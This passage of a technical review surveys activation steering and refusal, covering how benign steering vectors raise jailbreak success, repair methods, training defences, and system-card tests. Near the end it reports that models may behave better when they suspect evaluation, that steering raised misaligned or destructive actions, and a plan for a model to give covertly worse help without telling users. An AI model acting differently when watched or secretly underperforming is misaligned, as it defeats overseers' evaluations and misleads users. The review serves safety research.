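A correlation doesn't show that the overlap causes the change in safety. To find out, Li and colleagues removed it. With r scaled to length one, the corrected vector is

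v′ = v − (v·r)r

Partial orthogonalisation applies the same subtraction to a vector for false refusals, whereas the vectors here represent unrelated traits. Suppose the refusal direction is r = (1, 0) and the steering vector is v = (−3, 4). Subtracting v's component along r leaves (0, 4), which no longer pushes against refusal. If refusal depended only on r, the corrected vector should leave the attack success rate unchanged.

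In practice, most of the effect remained. The average absolute change in attack success rate shrank by 11% in Qwen 3B and by 15% to 25% in the other five models. In Qwen 14B under prefix injection, for example, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points. The change shrank in every model and under every attack, so the overlap causes some of the effect.

The cosine predicts 85% of the variation but accounts for about a fifth of the effect. This may be because vectors that point against refusal also share a broader tendency, such as eagerness to answer, that lies mostly outside r and causes most of the damage. The cosine would then be partly a marker for that tendency, and subtracting r would leave most of it in place.

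Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that refusal has several dimensions, so a vector with one refusal direction removed can still weaken refusal along another. Li and Kasneci cite two 2025 studies in support. Pan and colleagues found one dominant direction and several lesser ones, and Wollschläger and colleagues found several perpendicular directions that each affect refusal. The explanation also fits Wang, Miehling and colleagues' finding that different single directions control safety-trained refusals about equally well.

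The other explanation is that later layers rebuild the refusal component, since a vector that is perpendicular to refusal at the steered layer may not stay perpendicular. For example, if a later layer subtracted half of an activation's second number from its first, the corrected vector (0, 4) would become (−2, 4), restoring two-thirds of the original push against refusal.

The two explanations need different fixes. If refusal has several dimensions, a developer could remove more directions from the vector. If later layers rebuild the component, checking only the steered layer won't be enough, however many directions the check covers. Li and colleagues did not test one explanation against the other, and both may be true.

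### Harmful vectors with almost no overlap

Korznikov and colleagues reject the overlap account for sparse-autoencoder features. The features that broke refusal in Llama-3.1-8B had cosine similarities near zero with a known refusal direction. Steering also did less harm in later layers, so they conclude that it disrupts how the model forms a refusal and doesn't just suppress an existing signal.

The type of vector could explain much of this disagreement. Li and colleagues averaged differences between answers about broad traits, and such averages can easily overlap with the refusal direction. Sparse-autoencoder features are much narrower. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If every feature's cosine with the refusal direction is that small, overlap hardly varies and can't predict which features do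 harm.

In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, which used large pushes, a feature that broke one refusal usually didn't break others, and the average rate of harmful answers was low. A push along a shared refusal direction should instead weaken refusal of many requests at once, so two mechanisms seem likely. Overlap with the refusal direction shifts the refusal margin for every request, while a large push in almost any direction disrupts later computation in ways that vary by request.

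Vector type is probably not the whole explanation. Li and Kasneci steered Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the harmful features, using the same difference-in-means method as Li and colleagues, and steering in either direction weakened refusal. Under AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak, the attack success rate rose by 30 points at a strength of 1.5 and by 24 points at −1.5, averaged over three traits. If overlap were the only mechanism, one direction should have weakened refusal and the other strengthened it, as broadly happened in the two Qwen models. Llama-3.1-8B may therefore be more easily disrupted by steering of any kind. To settle this, researchers would need to test both types of vector in one model, at the same layer and with the same vector length.

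### Predicting side effects before steering

A much broader study also casts doubt on the cosine check. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, empathy and strictness in refusing, changed all the others. They used Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed their own target. The models answered 96 prompts at five steering strengths. The prompts fell into six groups, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. Gemma-4-31B scored each reply on every behaviour, mostly from 1 to 4.

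Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in between a third and a half of all pairs, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its own. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. In a small control, random directions at more than seven times the usual strength moved scores by only about 0.007.

Many side effects between pairs of behaviours occurred in only one direction or had opposite signs in the two directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't capture this asymmetry because cos(v, u) equals cos(u, v). In Ong and colleagues' tests on held-out behaviours, the plain cosine explained at most 19% of the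 variation in side effects, and the best adjusted version 23%.

The cosine predicted a vector's effect even less well for refusal. If vectors that point towards the refusal direction strengthened refusal, their cosine with that direction should correlate positively with their measured effect. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models, and the confidence intervals rule out a correlation above 0.2.

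This result seems to directly contradict Li and colleagues, and a difference between models can't explain it because both studies include Qwen2.5-7B. But the tests were very different. Only one of Ong and colleagues' six groups of prompts concerned harm, and it contained borderline requests and no jailbreaks. They also built their directions from prompts that express or suppress a behaviour, not from harmful and harmless requests. Overlap might predict how a model responds to a jailbreak but not how cautious it is in everyday use. As with Korznikov and colleagues' features, a low cosine gives developers no evidence that a vector is safe.

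Ong and colleagues propose a better forecast, which follows the vector through the model:

predicted effect = (Wv)·p

Here W is a linear map that estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear four or five layers later, and p is a probe that detects the target behaviour at that later layer. Together they account for some of the later layers' effect on a vector, which a cosine at the steered layer misses. W and p come from at most about 2,000 ordinary replies per model, whereas measuring all the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered replies.

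The forecast ranked side effects better than the cosine did, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 against 0.14 to 0.28. It predicted the right direction for 68% to 78% of the tenth of effects it ranked largest, but the cosine did so for 66% to 75% of its own top tenth, and the difference was not statistically significant. The forecast's top tenth contained only about a fifth of the effects that were actually largest. On four core safety behaviours, the rank correlation was about 0.18 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-7B. A developer could use such a forecast to decide what to test first, but it misses too much to replace the tests.

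### Repairing a vector with better data

A developer who finds that a vector weakens refusal can try to repair it, most simply by changing the examples it is built from. Xiong and colleagues first built their compliance vector from harmless instructions alone. For a second version, STEER-BIND, they used 50 harmless instructions paired with compliant replies and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals.

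In Llama-3-8B, STEER-BIND cut the attack success rate from 36% to 5% on direct requests and from 93% to 76% under the CoP attack. The unsteered model's rates in the main experiment were 2% and 71%, so STEER-BIND removed most of the increase caused by steering. With STEER-BIND, the model refused 1% of harmless requests, compared with 0% with the original vector and 2% without steering.

The vector was meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, but the last figure, a difference of one request in a hundred, is too small to show that it still does. Goyal and Daumé's similar explicit control did not make Llama-3.1-8B safer under jailbreaks when they used a difference in means, so the improvement under CoP needs to be replicated on other models. STEER-BIND's results provide no evidence about format vectors such as the one for JSON.

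### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci instead repair a finished vector. They keep the subtraction that Li and colleagues used but learn which direction to subtract. (They call the method CAST, but it has nothing to do with the gated steering method of that name.) With u as the learned direction, scaled to length one, the repaired vector is

v* = v − (u·v)u

rescaled to the length of v. The search for u starts at random and minimises a safety loss under two constraints, one on the intended effect and one on false refusals.

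The safety loss is the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered models' predictions for the first four tokens of replies to harmful requests, restricted to typical refusal tokens such as "cannot". Unlike the full KL divergence, this restricted version can be negative when steering makes those tokens more likely. The search therefore favours vectors that make the model refuse harmful requests more than it did before steering.

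For the intended effect, the full KL divergence between the repaired and original vectors must stay below a small limit on prompts that bring out the trait. For false refusals, the probability of refusal tokens on harmless requests must not rise above the unsteered model's. Each constraint has a penalty weight λ, which changes after every step:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(loss − limit))

where η is a step size. The penalty grows while the vector breaks the limit and shrinks once it complies, so nobody has to tune the balance by hand.

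The table repeats the attack success rates given earlier for three traits and seven forms of request. It adds the rates after two repairs, one that removes the standard refusal direction and one that removes the learned direction. Each cell gives the average, then the worst case.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
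| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% / 43.5% | 35.0% / 63.5% | 33.6% / 61.4% | 15.7% / 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% / 20.6% | 26.8% / 59.5% | 18.8% / 35.9% | 7.5% / 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% / 4.7% | 12.5% / 51.2% | 10.8% / 51.4% | 2.3% / 8.3% |

Again, removing the standard refusal direction helped only a little, and in Llama it did not improve the worst case. Removing the learned direction brought all three models back to about their unsteered level or below it. The repair also worked against three automated attacks that Li and Kasneci had left out of the training data. On Qwen2.5-14B at a strength of 1.5, for example, the original vectors raised AutoDAN's success rate by 47.7 points, and the repaired ones raised it by 1.4.

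Li and Kasneci report that the repaired vectors never raised the attack success rate more than 5 points above the unsteered level, but this holds only for averages over the three traits. With the repaired corrigibility vector in Llama at a strength of 1.5, prefix injection still succeeded 12.5 points more often than without steering, compared with 47.2 points more often with the original vector. The individual figures matter more than the averages because a developer deploys a particular vector.

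After the repair, the vectors had 88% to 113% of their original effect on the traits, depending on the model, as rated by GPT-4o. False refusals on XSTest stayed within 3.2 points of the unsteered rate. But when Li and Kasneci repaired Llama's corrigibility vector without either constraint, false refusals rose by 50 points.

They also tried a vector for concise replies, which is closer to what a product might use. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the average attack success rate by 8 points. After the repair, the rate was 12.3 points below the unsteered level, and the replies were just as short.

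### Is the safety cost really a separate part of the vector?

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector can be separated from the useful part. Their results show that a safe vector with nearly the same effect exists, which is what a developer needs. It is less clear whether the method finds this vector by removing a harmful part, because u is unconstrained and the result is rescaled, so v* can be any vector of the same length less than 90 degrees from v.

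In the earlier example, r = (1, 0) and v = (−3, 4). If the search settles on u = (−0.8, 0.6), subtracting that direction from v leaves (0.84, 1.12), and rescaling to the original length of 5 gives (3, 4). The useful second component is still 4, but the first has changed from −3 to +3, so the vector now strengthens refusal instead of weakening it. Something similar must have happened in the Qwen models, because a vector with no effect on refusal would have left the attack success rate at its unsteered level.

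A plain push towards refusal doesn't explain all the results either, because reversing its sign should weaken refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the repaired vectors reduced the success of a persona-based jailbreak with either sign, by 11 points at a strength of 1 and by 29 points at −1. The margin model can't produce this result because it has a single straight axis.

Li and Kasneci also removed two, four or eight directions from Qwen2.5-7B's power-seeking vector, with no clear benefit. Removing two lowered the attack success rate slightly more than removing one, but it cut the effect on the trait by more than half. Removing one direction is always enough to remove one vector's overlap with refusal, however many dimensions refusal has, so this result doesn't show that refusal has only one. For example, suppose refusal occupies the first two of three axes and a vector is (−3, −4, 5). Its overlap with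 refusal is (−3, −4, 0), which is a single direction, and removing that direction leaves (0, 0, 5).

The directions learned for different traits are more informative. Their cosines with each other ranged from 0.24 to 0.84. They would be close to 1 if every vector weakened refusal along the same direction. This fits a refusal mechanism with several dimensions, although the constraint on each trait's effect could also have made the directions differ.

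It also means a repair doesn't transfer well between steering vectors. Li and Kasneci averaged the three learned directions and removed the result from a sycophancy vector, which reduced the rise in attack success in Qwen2.5-7B from 10.6 points to 4.7. Removing a direction learned for that vector lowered the attack success rate to 5.5 points below the unsteered level. A developer would therefore have to repeat the procedure for each vector, which takes about 90 minutes on one data-centre GPU for a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

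### Matching activations in a later layer

OPIUM, the method of Aravindan and colleagues, drops the idea of removing a direction and learns a new vector outright. It aims to reproduce the steered model's activations where steering is useful and the unsteered model's activations where steering is dangerous. If z(v, x) is the last token's activation a few layers after the steered one, for prompt x and vector v, the loss is

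L(v) = ‖z(v, x) − z(v₀, x)‖² + λ‖z(v, y) − z(0, y)‖²

where v₀ is the original vector, x is a prompt that calls for the intended behaviour, y is a harmful request and λ sets the weight on safety. The new vector keeps the length of the old one. Because the comparison takes place downstream, it also penalises any change to refusal that the layers in between rebuild. The method needs only 32 prompts of each kind and takes minutes.

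For corrigibility in Qwen2.5-7B, the original vector gave an attack success rate of 45.0% on HarmBench's direct requests. OPIUM's best setting lowered this to 26.6%, just below the unsteered 28.7%. The result depended on the comparison layer. Comparing activations two layers later gave 32.2%, and comparing the model's final output gave 34.1%, both worse than no steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, all three layers tested for corrigibility brought the rate below the unsteered 25.6%. Multiple-choice scores for corrigibility in Qwen barely changed with the layer, so they wouldn't help a developer choose one, and Aravindan and colleagues say they have no principled way to choose the layer.

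OPIUM did not test jailbreaks, so its results do not address the main risk that Goyal and Daumé identified. Li and Kasneci's repair has much better support on this point.

Aravindan and colleagues also used OPIUM in reverse, to stop a refusal vector from blocking harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal vector cut the attack success rate from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut the share of harmless requests that the model fully answered from 56.3% to 38.4%. The repaired vector raised that share to 61.3%, above the unsteered level, but attacks succeeded 27.5% of the time, which erased almost three-quarters of the safety gain. In Llama, the repaired vector gave up half the safety gain and recovered less than half of the lost answers. A fixed vector is poorly suited to this job because, unlike AlphaSteer's matrix, it can't adjust its push to the request.

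Some wanted and unwanted effects may be impossible to separate by making the steered model match the unsteered one on harmful requests. Aravindan and colleagues give the example of a vector that makes a model reply in another language. The model should refuse in that language too, but matching would push its refusals back into English.

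## How post-training changes a model's response to steering

A developer who controls training can change the model as well as repair the steering vector. Post-training largely determines where in the model refusal happens and how wide the refusal margin is before steering, so the same steering can have little effect on one model and severely damage another.

### Three ways to teach refusal

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples that included refusals. The second was SFT with reasoning, where the examples also explained why a request was safe or harmful before responding to it. The third was ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, much as DPO does. They did not test RLHF or DPO.

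The table shows the results before any steering. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, as judged by Llama Guard 3. The second is the false refusal rate on XSTest, measured by searching for stock phrases.

| Model | Pretrained only | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% / 6.0% | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
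| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1% / 0.4% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% / 17.2% | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO blocked the most attacks on every model, but part of its advantage may come from its training data. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs a rejected response for every prompt, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts built from the safety data. All these models are also cruder than released ones. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, the standard chat version of Llama-3.1-8B refused only 8% of XSTest's harmless questions.

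### Where each method puts refusal

To locate refusal, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem first measured the length of the refusal direction relative to the activations at each layer. They call the five layers where this ratio is highest the recognition layers.

They then used activation patching, which tests what a layer contributes. The model reads a harmful prompt, but at one layer the researchers replace its activation with the one from a harmless prompt. The score is the gap between the model's preference for the likeliest refusing token and for the likeliest complying token:

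effect = (score after the swap − score on the harmful prompt) / (score on the harmless prompt − score on the harmful prompt)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score is 4 on the harmful prompt, −4 on the harmless one and 2 after the swap. The effect is −2/−8, or 0.25, so swapping this layer's activation moves the score a quarter of the way from refusing to complying. The five layers with the largest effects are the execution layers, which tend to come late in the network.

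SFT and ORPO produced similar refusal directions in all three models, while training with reasoning produced a different one. In Llama and Qwen, the direction peaked between layers 22 and 30 after SFT or ORPO but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning. In Llama, the training method also changed which parts of the model had the largest effect. After SFT, it was a single attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was the feed-forward part of layer 31, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several feed-forward parts. Qwen relied on feed-forward parts after all three kinds of training.

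### Steering the trained models

The next test added the refusal direction at either the recognition layers or the execution layers and measured attack success on 250 WildJailbreak prompts. Each cell below gives attack success at steering strength 0, then 20.

| Model and training | Layers steered | Attack success | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | Recognition | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
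| | Execution | 43.2% → 39.6% | 53.5% → 55.5% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | Recognition | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| | Execution | 38.0% → 32.8% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| Gemma, ORPO | The two overlap | 3.2% → 2.8% | 45.0% → 47.0% |
| Qwen, SFT | Recognition | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| | Execution | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | The two overlap | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |
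| Qwen, ORPO | Recognition | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |
| | Execution | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |

Training affects how well steering works, but no training method makes every model easy to steer. Training with reasoning produced the most steerable version of Gemma but the least steerable version of Qwen. After ORPO, Gemma had almost nothing left for steering to improve.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem conclude that steering works consistently better at the recognition layers, but their figures include an exception. In Qwen after ORPO, steering the execution layers cut attack success by slightly more points than steering the recognition layers, and it preserved the model's MMLU score.

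Small differences in the table mean little. Adding a vector at strength 0 should change nothing, yet the two unsteered results for the same Qwen model differ by 2.4 points on attacks and 7.5 points on MMLU. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem attribute such gaps to the steering software. They also ran each test only once.

Steering damaged Llama the most. At strength 10, it cut MMLU accuracy from 35.5% to zero in the SFT version, from 28.5% to zero in the ORPO version, and from 31.5% to 4% in the version trained with reasoning. The researchers take this as a sign that refusal and knowledge overlap in Llama. Another possible cause is that the added vector isn't scaled to the length of the activations, so the same strength can change one model's activations slightly and another's drastically. Other studies have steered the released Llama-3.1-8B with far less damage.

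The study does not report false refusals for steering towards refusal, so it can't show whether the steered models were better constrained or just more reluctant to answer. It does report them for steering away from refusal, which a developer might use to correct an overcautious model. In Gemma after ORPO, false refusals fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In Qwen after SFT, false refusals fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, but attack success rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. The refusal-margin model would explain the difference if ORPO had left Gemma with a wide margin on disguised requests, so few were close enough to the threshold to cross it.

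Steering a single attention head did not work. It barely changed attack success in Gemma after SFT, and steering away from refusal slightly increased false refusals in Gemma after ORPO. At strength 20, Llama wrote the word "I" repeatedly, which a search for refusal phrases could count as a refusal.

### Does varied wording spread refusal out?

Most refusals open in the same few ways. Labunets (2026) argues in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that this repetition is one reason refusal depends so heavily on a single direction.

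The argument starts with the size of the training signal at the last layer. If r is the first token of the example refusal, the gradient for the activation is

g = −w_r + Wp

where w_r is the vector the model uses to score token r, W holds those vectors for all tokens, and p is the model's current prediction. When every example refusal begins with "I", the term w_r is the same each time, so all the examples push the activations along a shared direction.

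Labunets measures the spread with the stable rank. For a matrix M with one row per request,

stable rank = (total squared length of the rows) / (the most of it that any one direction accounts for)

The stable rank is 1 when all the rows lie along one line and 16 when they divide equally among 16 perpendicular directions. To calculate it for the first tokens themselves, each refusal is represented by a row with a 1 in the column of its first token and zeros elsewhere. The total squared length of N refusals is then N, and the column of the most common token accounts for the largest share of it. If c refusals use that token, the stable rank is N/c. This is 2 if half the refusals begin with "I", and 16 if the refusals divide equally among 16 first tokens.

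The experiments used OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. Across 60 requests, the differences between its activations on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. To test whether varied refusal wording raises that number, Labunets finetuned the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions that it normally answers, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings for the refusals. He stopped each run once the model refused at least 60% of the questions, so that all versions started from a similar refusal rate.

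Finetuning on more refusal openings gave a higher stable rank, mostly in the middle and later layers, and disturbing the main refusal direction then removed fewer refusals. The same pattern appeared without finetuning, in groups of harmful requests chosen for how varied their refusals were.

This is promising because a developer can vary the wording of example refusals with almost no effort. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from one small model and, in the finetuning test, from refusals of harmless questions. Labunets measured resistance to a change in one direction only and says varied wording is unlikely to be a complete defence.

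He also compared versions of OLMo saved after successive stages of training. A working refusal direction was already present after SFT and kept nearly the same orientation through the later stages. But refusal was easier to disturb after DPO and the later reinforcement learning than after SFT alone, possibly because later training tied refusal more closely to that direction. The stages differed in data as well as training method, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

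Spreading refusal across several directions could both help and hurt a steering layer, though Labunets tested neither effect. A benign vector that opposes one refusal direction should do less harm if the others remain intact. But a refusal vector that follows only one direction might also do less good, and a developer would learn less from checking a new vector against that direction alone.

### Training a model to expect steering

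Steering produces activations unlike any that occurred in the model's training, which may be why it damages the model's answers. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, proposed an early remedy called KL-then-steer, which trains the model while steering it and then applies the steering layer.

The training adds a random steering vector v, runs the model on a harmless prompt x, and compares its predictions with those of the original, unsteered model:

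loss = average over v and x of KL(trained model steered with v, original model without steering)

KL is the divergence defined earlier, with the steered model's probabilities as p. The vectors contrast unpleasant concepts, such as crime, with innocent ones, such as tennis, and their strength and sign vary at random. Some batches use no steering, so that the model also works normally without it.

This loss trains the model to ignore steering on ordinary questions. Jailbreaks look different enough from those questions that steering still works on them. The method therefore depends on the training not generalising to jailbreaks, because the model would then ignore steering there too.

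Stickland and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a vector meant to make the model more harmless. GPT-3.5 judged the replies to a set of plain and disguised requests. A second attack started the model's reply with harmful text, and GPT-4 judged the replies to 50 requests. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary conversation out of 10. The table gives steering strengths without their sign.

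| Model | Strength | Jailbreak success | Success with prefilled reply | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| DPO | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| | 0.125 | 13.4% | 80% | 6.17 |
| KL-then-steer and DPO | 0 | 16.2% | 82% | 6.57 |
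| | 0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

The training reduced the side effects of steering. At strength 0.5, the trained model resisted jailbreaks as well as the original did at 0.75, and it lost 0.1 points of conversation quality instead of 1.9. It also handled a vector against sycophancy better, even though that vector was not used in training, so the model had learned something general about being steered.

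Steering was a weak safety measure. DPO without steering blocked more jailbreaks than steering did in either the original model or the KL-then-steer model. Adding steering to DPO lowered the jailbreak rate by less than one percentage point and made the second attack slightly more successful. Stickland and colleagues suggest that the vector added little because they made it from the same kind of data they used for DPO. They report in their abstract that combining all three reduced jailbreaks by 44%, but the rates in the table fell from 20.3% to 13.5%, a reduction of a third.

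Steering the original model only on prompts that Llama Guard 2 selected worked about as well as giving the model extra KL-then-steer training and steering it on every prompt.

### Training a model to see through disguises

KL-then-steer makes harmless requests less sensitive to steering. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) works on harmful requests, and it tries to cancel the effect of a disguise. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* applies it to five reasoning models, with about 100 pairs of requests for each. Every pair consists of a plain harmful request and a disguised version. The loss is

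L = sum over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(disguised, trained model) − h(plain, original model)‖²

The shared tokens are those that end both prompts, usually about six markers that close the user's message and open the reply. A second term applies the same loss to ordinary harmless requests to keep the model's behaviour on them stable. OPIUM uses a similar comparison of activations to learn a vector, whereas ACT uses it to change the weights.

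The rival method, Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT), trains the model to write the same reply to both versions. For a reasoning model, this means copying the whole chain of thought. Both methods did well against fixed jailbreaks of HarmBench requests, and ACT kept attack success at or below 4% on four of the five models. The researchers then trained an attacking model against each defended one. These attackers broke the undefended models almost every time, but their success rate was near zero on three of the models defended with ACT. BCT held up much less reliably. ACT lowered MMLU scores by a few points.

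To help locate where the defence operates, the researchers replaced the model's chain of thought with one that already contained a decision to comply. Models trained with BCT often complied, while models trained with ACT continued to refuse. ACT therefore seems to settle the decision before the reasoning begins, at the tokens where the training applied its loss.

This also explains why the training yields a steering vector. A disguise moves a request's activation away from that of the plain request, and ACT learns to move it back. If many disguises cause roughly the same displacement, one correction will serve for most of them. The researchers estimated it by averaging the difference between the trained and original models' activations at the shared tokens:

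d = mean of (h in the trained model − h in the original model), scaled to length one

Adding d to the original Qwen3-8B is the refusal steering described earlier, which didn't make the model refuse harmless requests up to a strength of about 5. Subtracting d from the trained version undid its defence. With d added to one model and subtracted from the other at a strength of about 5, the two refused equally often, and by 10 they had nearly swapped behaviour. Steering weak enough to avoid refusing harmless requests therefore provides only part of the trained model's protection. Unlike a fixed vector, the trained weights can respond differently to a jailbreak and an ordinary question.

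The subtraction result also shows that ACT makes a model much better at resisting disguised prompts but does not protect it against changes made directly to its activations. A benign vector that points against d could therefore weaken the defence, but the study's main experiments do not include benign vectors.

Latent adversarial training addresses such pushes directly. For each harmful training request, it searches for the change to the activations, up to a set size, that does most to produce a harmful answer, then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway. With θ as the weights, δ as the change and ε as the limit on its length, the aim is to

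minimise over θ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(h + δ)

KL-then-steer averages over a sample of steering vectors, while latent adversarial training uses the worst case. In principle, latent adversarial training prepares the model for any steering vector with α‖v‖ below ε, whatever the vector's purpose, which makes it the most natural preparation for benign steering. The guarantee would hold only for requests like those in the training data, and only if the search found the worst case.

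### Models that correct themselves while steered

Some models resist steering without being trained to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them with unrelated sparse-autoencoder features. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began to write about standing and sitting, stopped to say it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly sensible explanation.

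Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B recovered in this way in 3.8% of its replies, and the four smaller models did so in under 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart. Instructing the large model to get back on track if it went off topic raised its rate to 14.8%. Finetuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but no more successfully.

A control experiment suggests that the model corrects itself because it reads the off-topic text, not because it senses the vector. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the off-topic opening of a steered reply and let it continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model, so the text alone is enough to trigger a correction.

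It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Under continued steering, replies scored 8.7 for relevance on their own, 30.4 after an on-topic passage from an unsteered reply, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the correction's wording or from some internal mechanism.

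McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model might also resist a protective vector, because it can't distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering, and they list safety-related steering as an open question. Their control experiment suggests that resistance depends largely on the text the vector produces. A safety-trained model would have little to correct in a refusal of a harmful request, but it might correct a refusal to list the benefits of yoga. Such resistance would then mostly reduce false refusals. It might even interrupt a harmful answer that a benign vector had caused, though only after the model had written part of it.

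If an internal mechanism opposes the vector itself, it could weaken a protective vector regardless of the text. For now, the visible effect is too rare to matter much either way. But McKenzie and colleagues count only explicit restarts, so they would miss a model that gradually returns to its usual behaviour without one.

### Steering tests on production models

Outside researchers can't steer closed models, so the evidence about them comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. In its system cards, Anthropic uses steering mainly for testing. A model may behave better when it suspects it is being evaluated, so Anthropic suppresses the internal features linked to that suspicion and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

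*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that this suppression sometimes increased misaligned responses in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a similar finding from the Opus 4.6 model card. Suppression modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other tests.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus result. The model may be easier to misuse in real conditions than the evaluations suggest, or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. A third possibility is that the steering itself weakened refusal, since work on random vectors found that steering in almost any direction can do so somewhat. Comparing the result with the effect of random vectors of the same length, at the same layers, would help separate these explanations.

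*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering a production model with vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions reduced them. A developer who wanted a more cheerful assistant could therefore make it more destructive by accident. The summary gives no rates, so it doesn't show how serious the effect was.

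*Behold Mythos!* reports that the model card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, listed steering vectors among the methods Anthropic might use to make the model less effective at helping to build advanced AI. The aim was for the model to give worse help without telling the user, rather than refuse. After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced this arrangement within 48 hours, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users can see the switch.

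## How steering and system prompts combine and conflict

A developer who can't retrain a model can still write its system prompt and choose its steering vectors. Both change the model's activations, so they can reinforce each other or cancel each other out.

### How a system prompt moves activations

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, asked whether safety prompts work by helping a model recognise harm or by making it more likely to refuse in general. They paired 100 harmful questions with 100 harmless ones that used the same verbs, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. They compared activations at the last input token in eight open chat models, with and without each of three safety prompts.

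The prompts moved harmful and harmless questions in similar directions, usually partly towards refusal. They didn't noticeably widen the gap between the two kinds of question, which the models already separated without a prompt. Llama-2's false refusal rate rose from 4% to between 10% and 21%, depending on the prompt. The benefit varied between models. The shortest prompt cut compliance with harmful questions from 58% to 6% in one version of OpenChat-3.5, but only from 65% to 55% in an early Mistral model.

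The refusal-margin model can include this effect. If d(x) is the shift that the prompt causes for request x, and the two shifts simply add, the margin becomes

m′ = m + w·d(x) + α(w·v)

Unlike αv, which is the same for every request, the prompt's shift can depend on the request. Zheng and colleagues used this by replacing the words of a safety prompt with numbers trained to push harmful requests towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. When they started from Llama-2's official safety prompt, the training reduced compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests from 10.3% to 1.4%.

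The shift also varies from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured it by running a model on the same reply twice, with and without the instruction, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. A prompt for sycophancy moved some tokens of the reply a long way and barely touched others. A fixed vector pushes every token equally, so they designed a form of steering whose strength depends on the activation:

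h′ = h + α · max(0, g·h + c) · v

Training sets v, g and c so that the steered activations match those the prompt produces. For example, if c is −2, a token with g·h = 5 is steered with strength 3, and a token with g·h = 1 is not steered.

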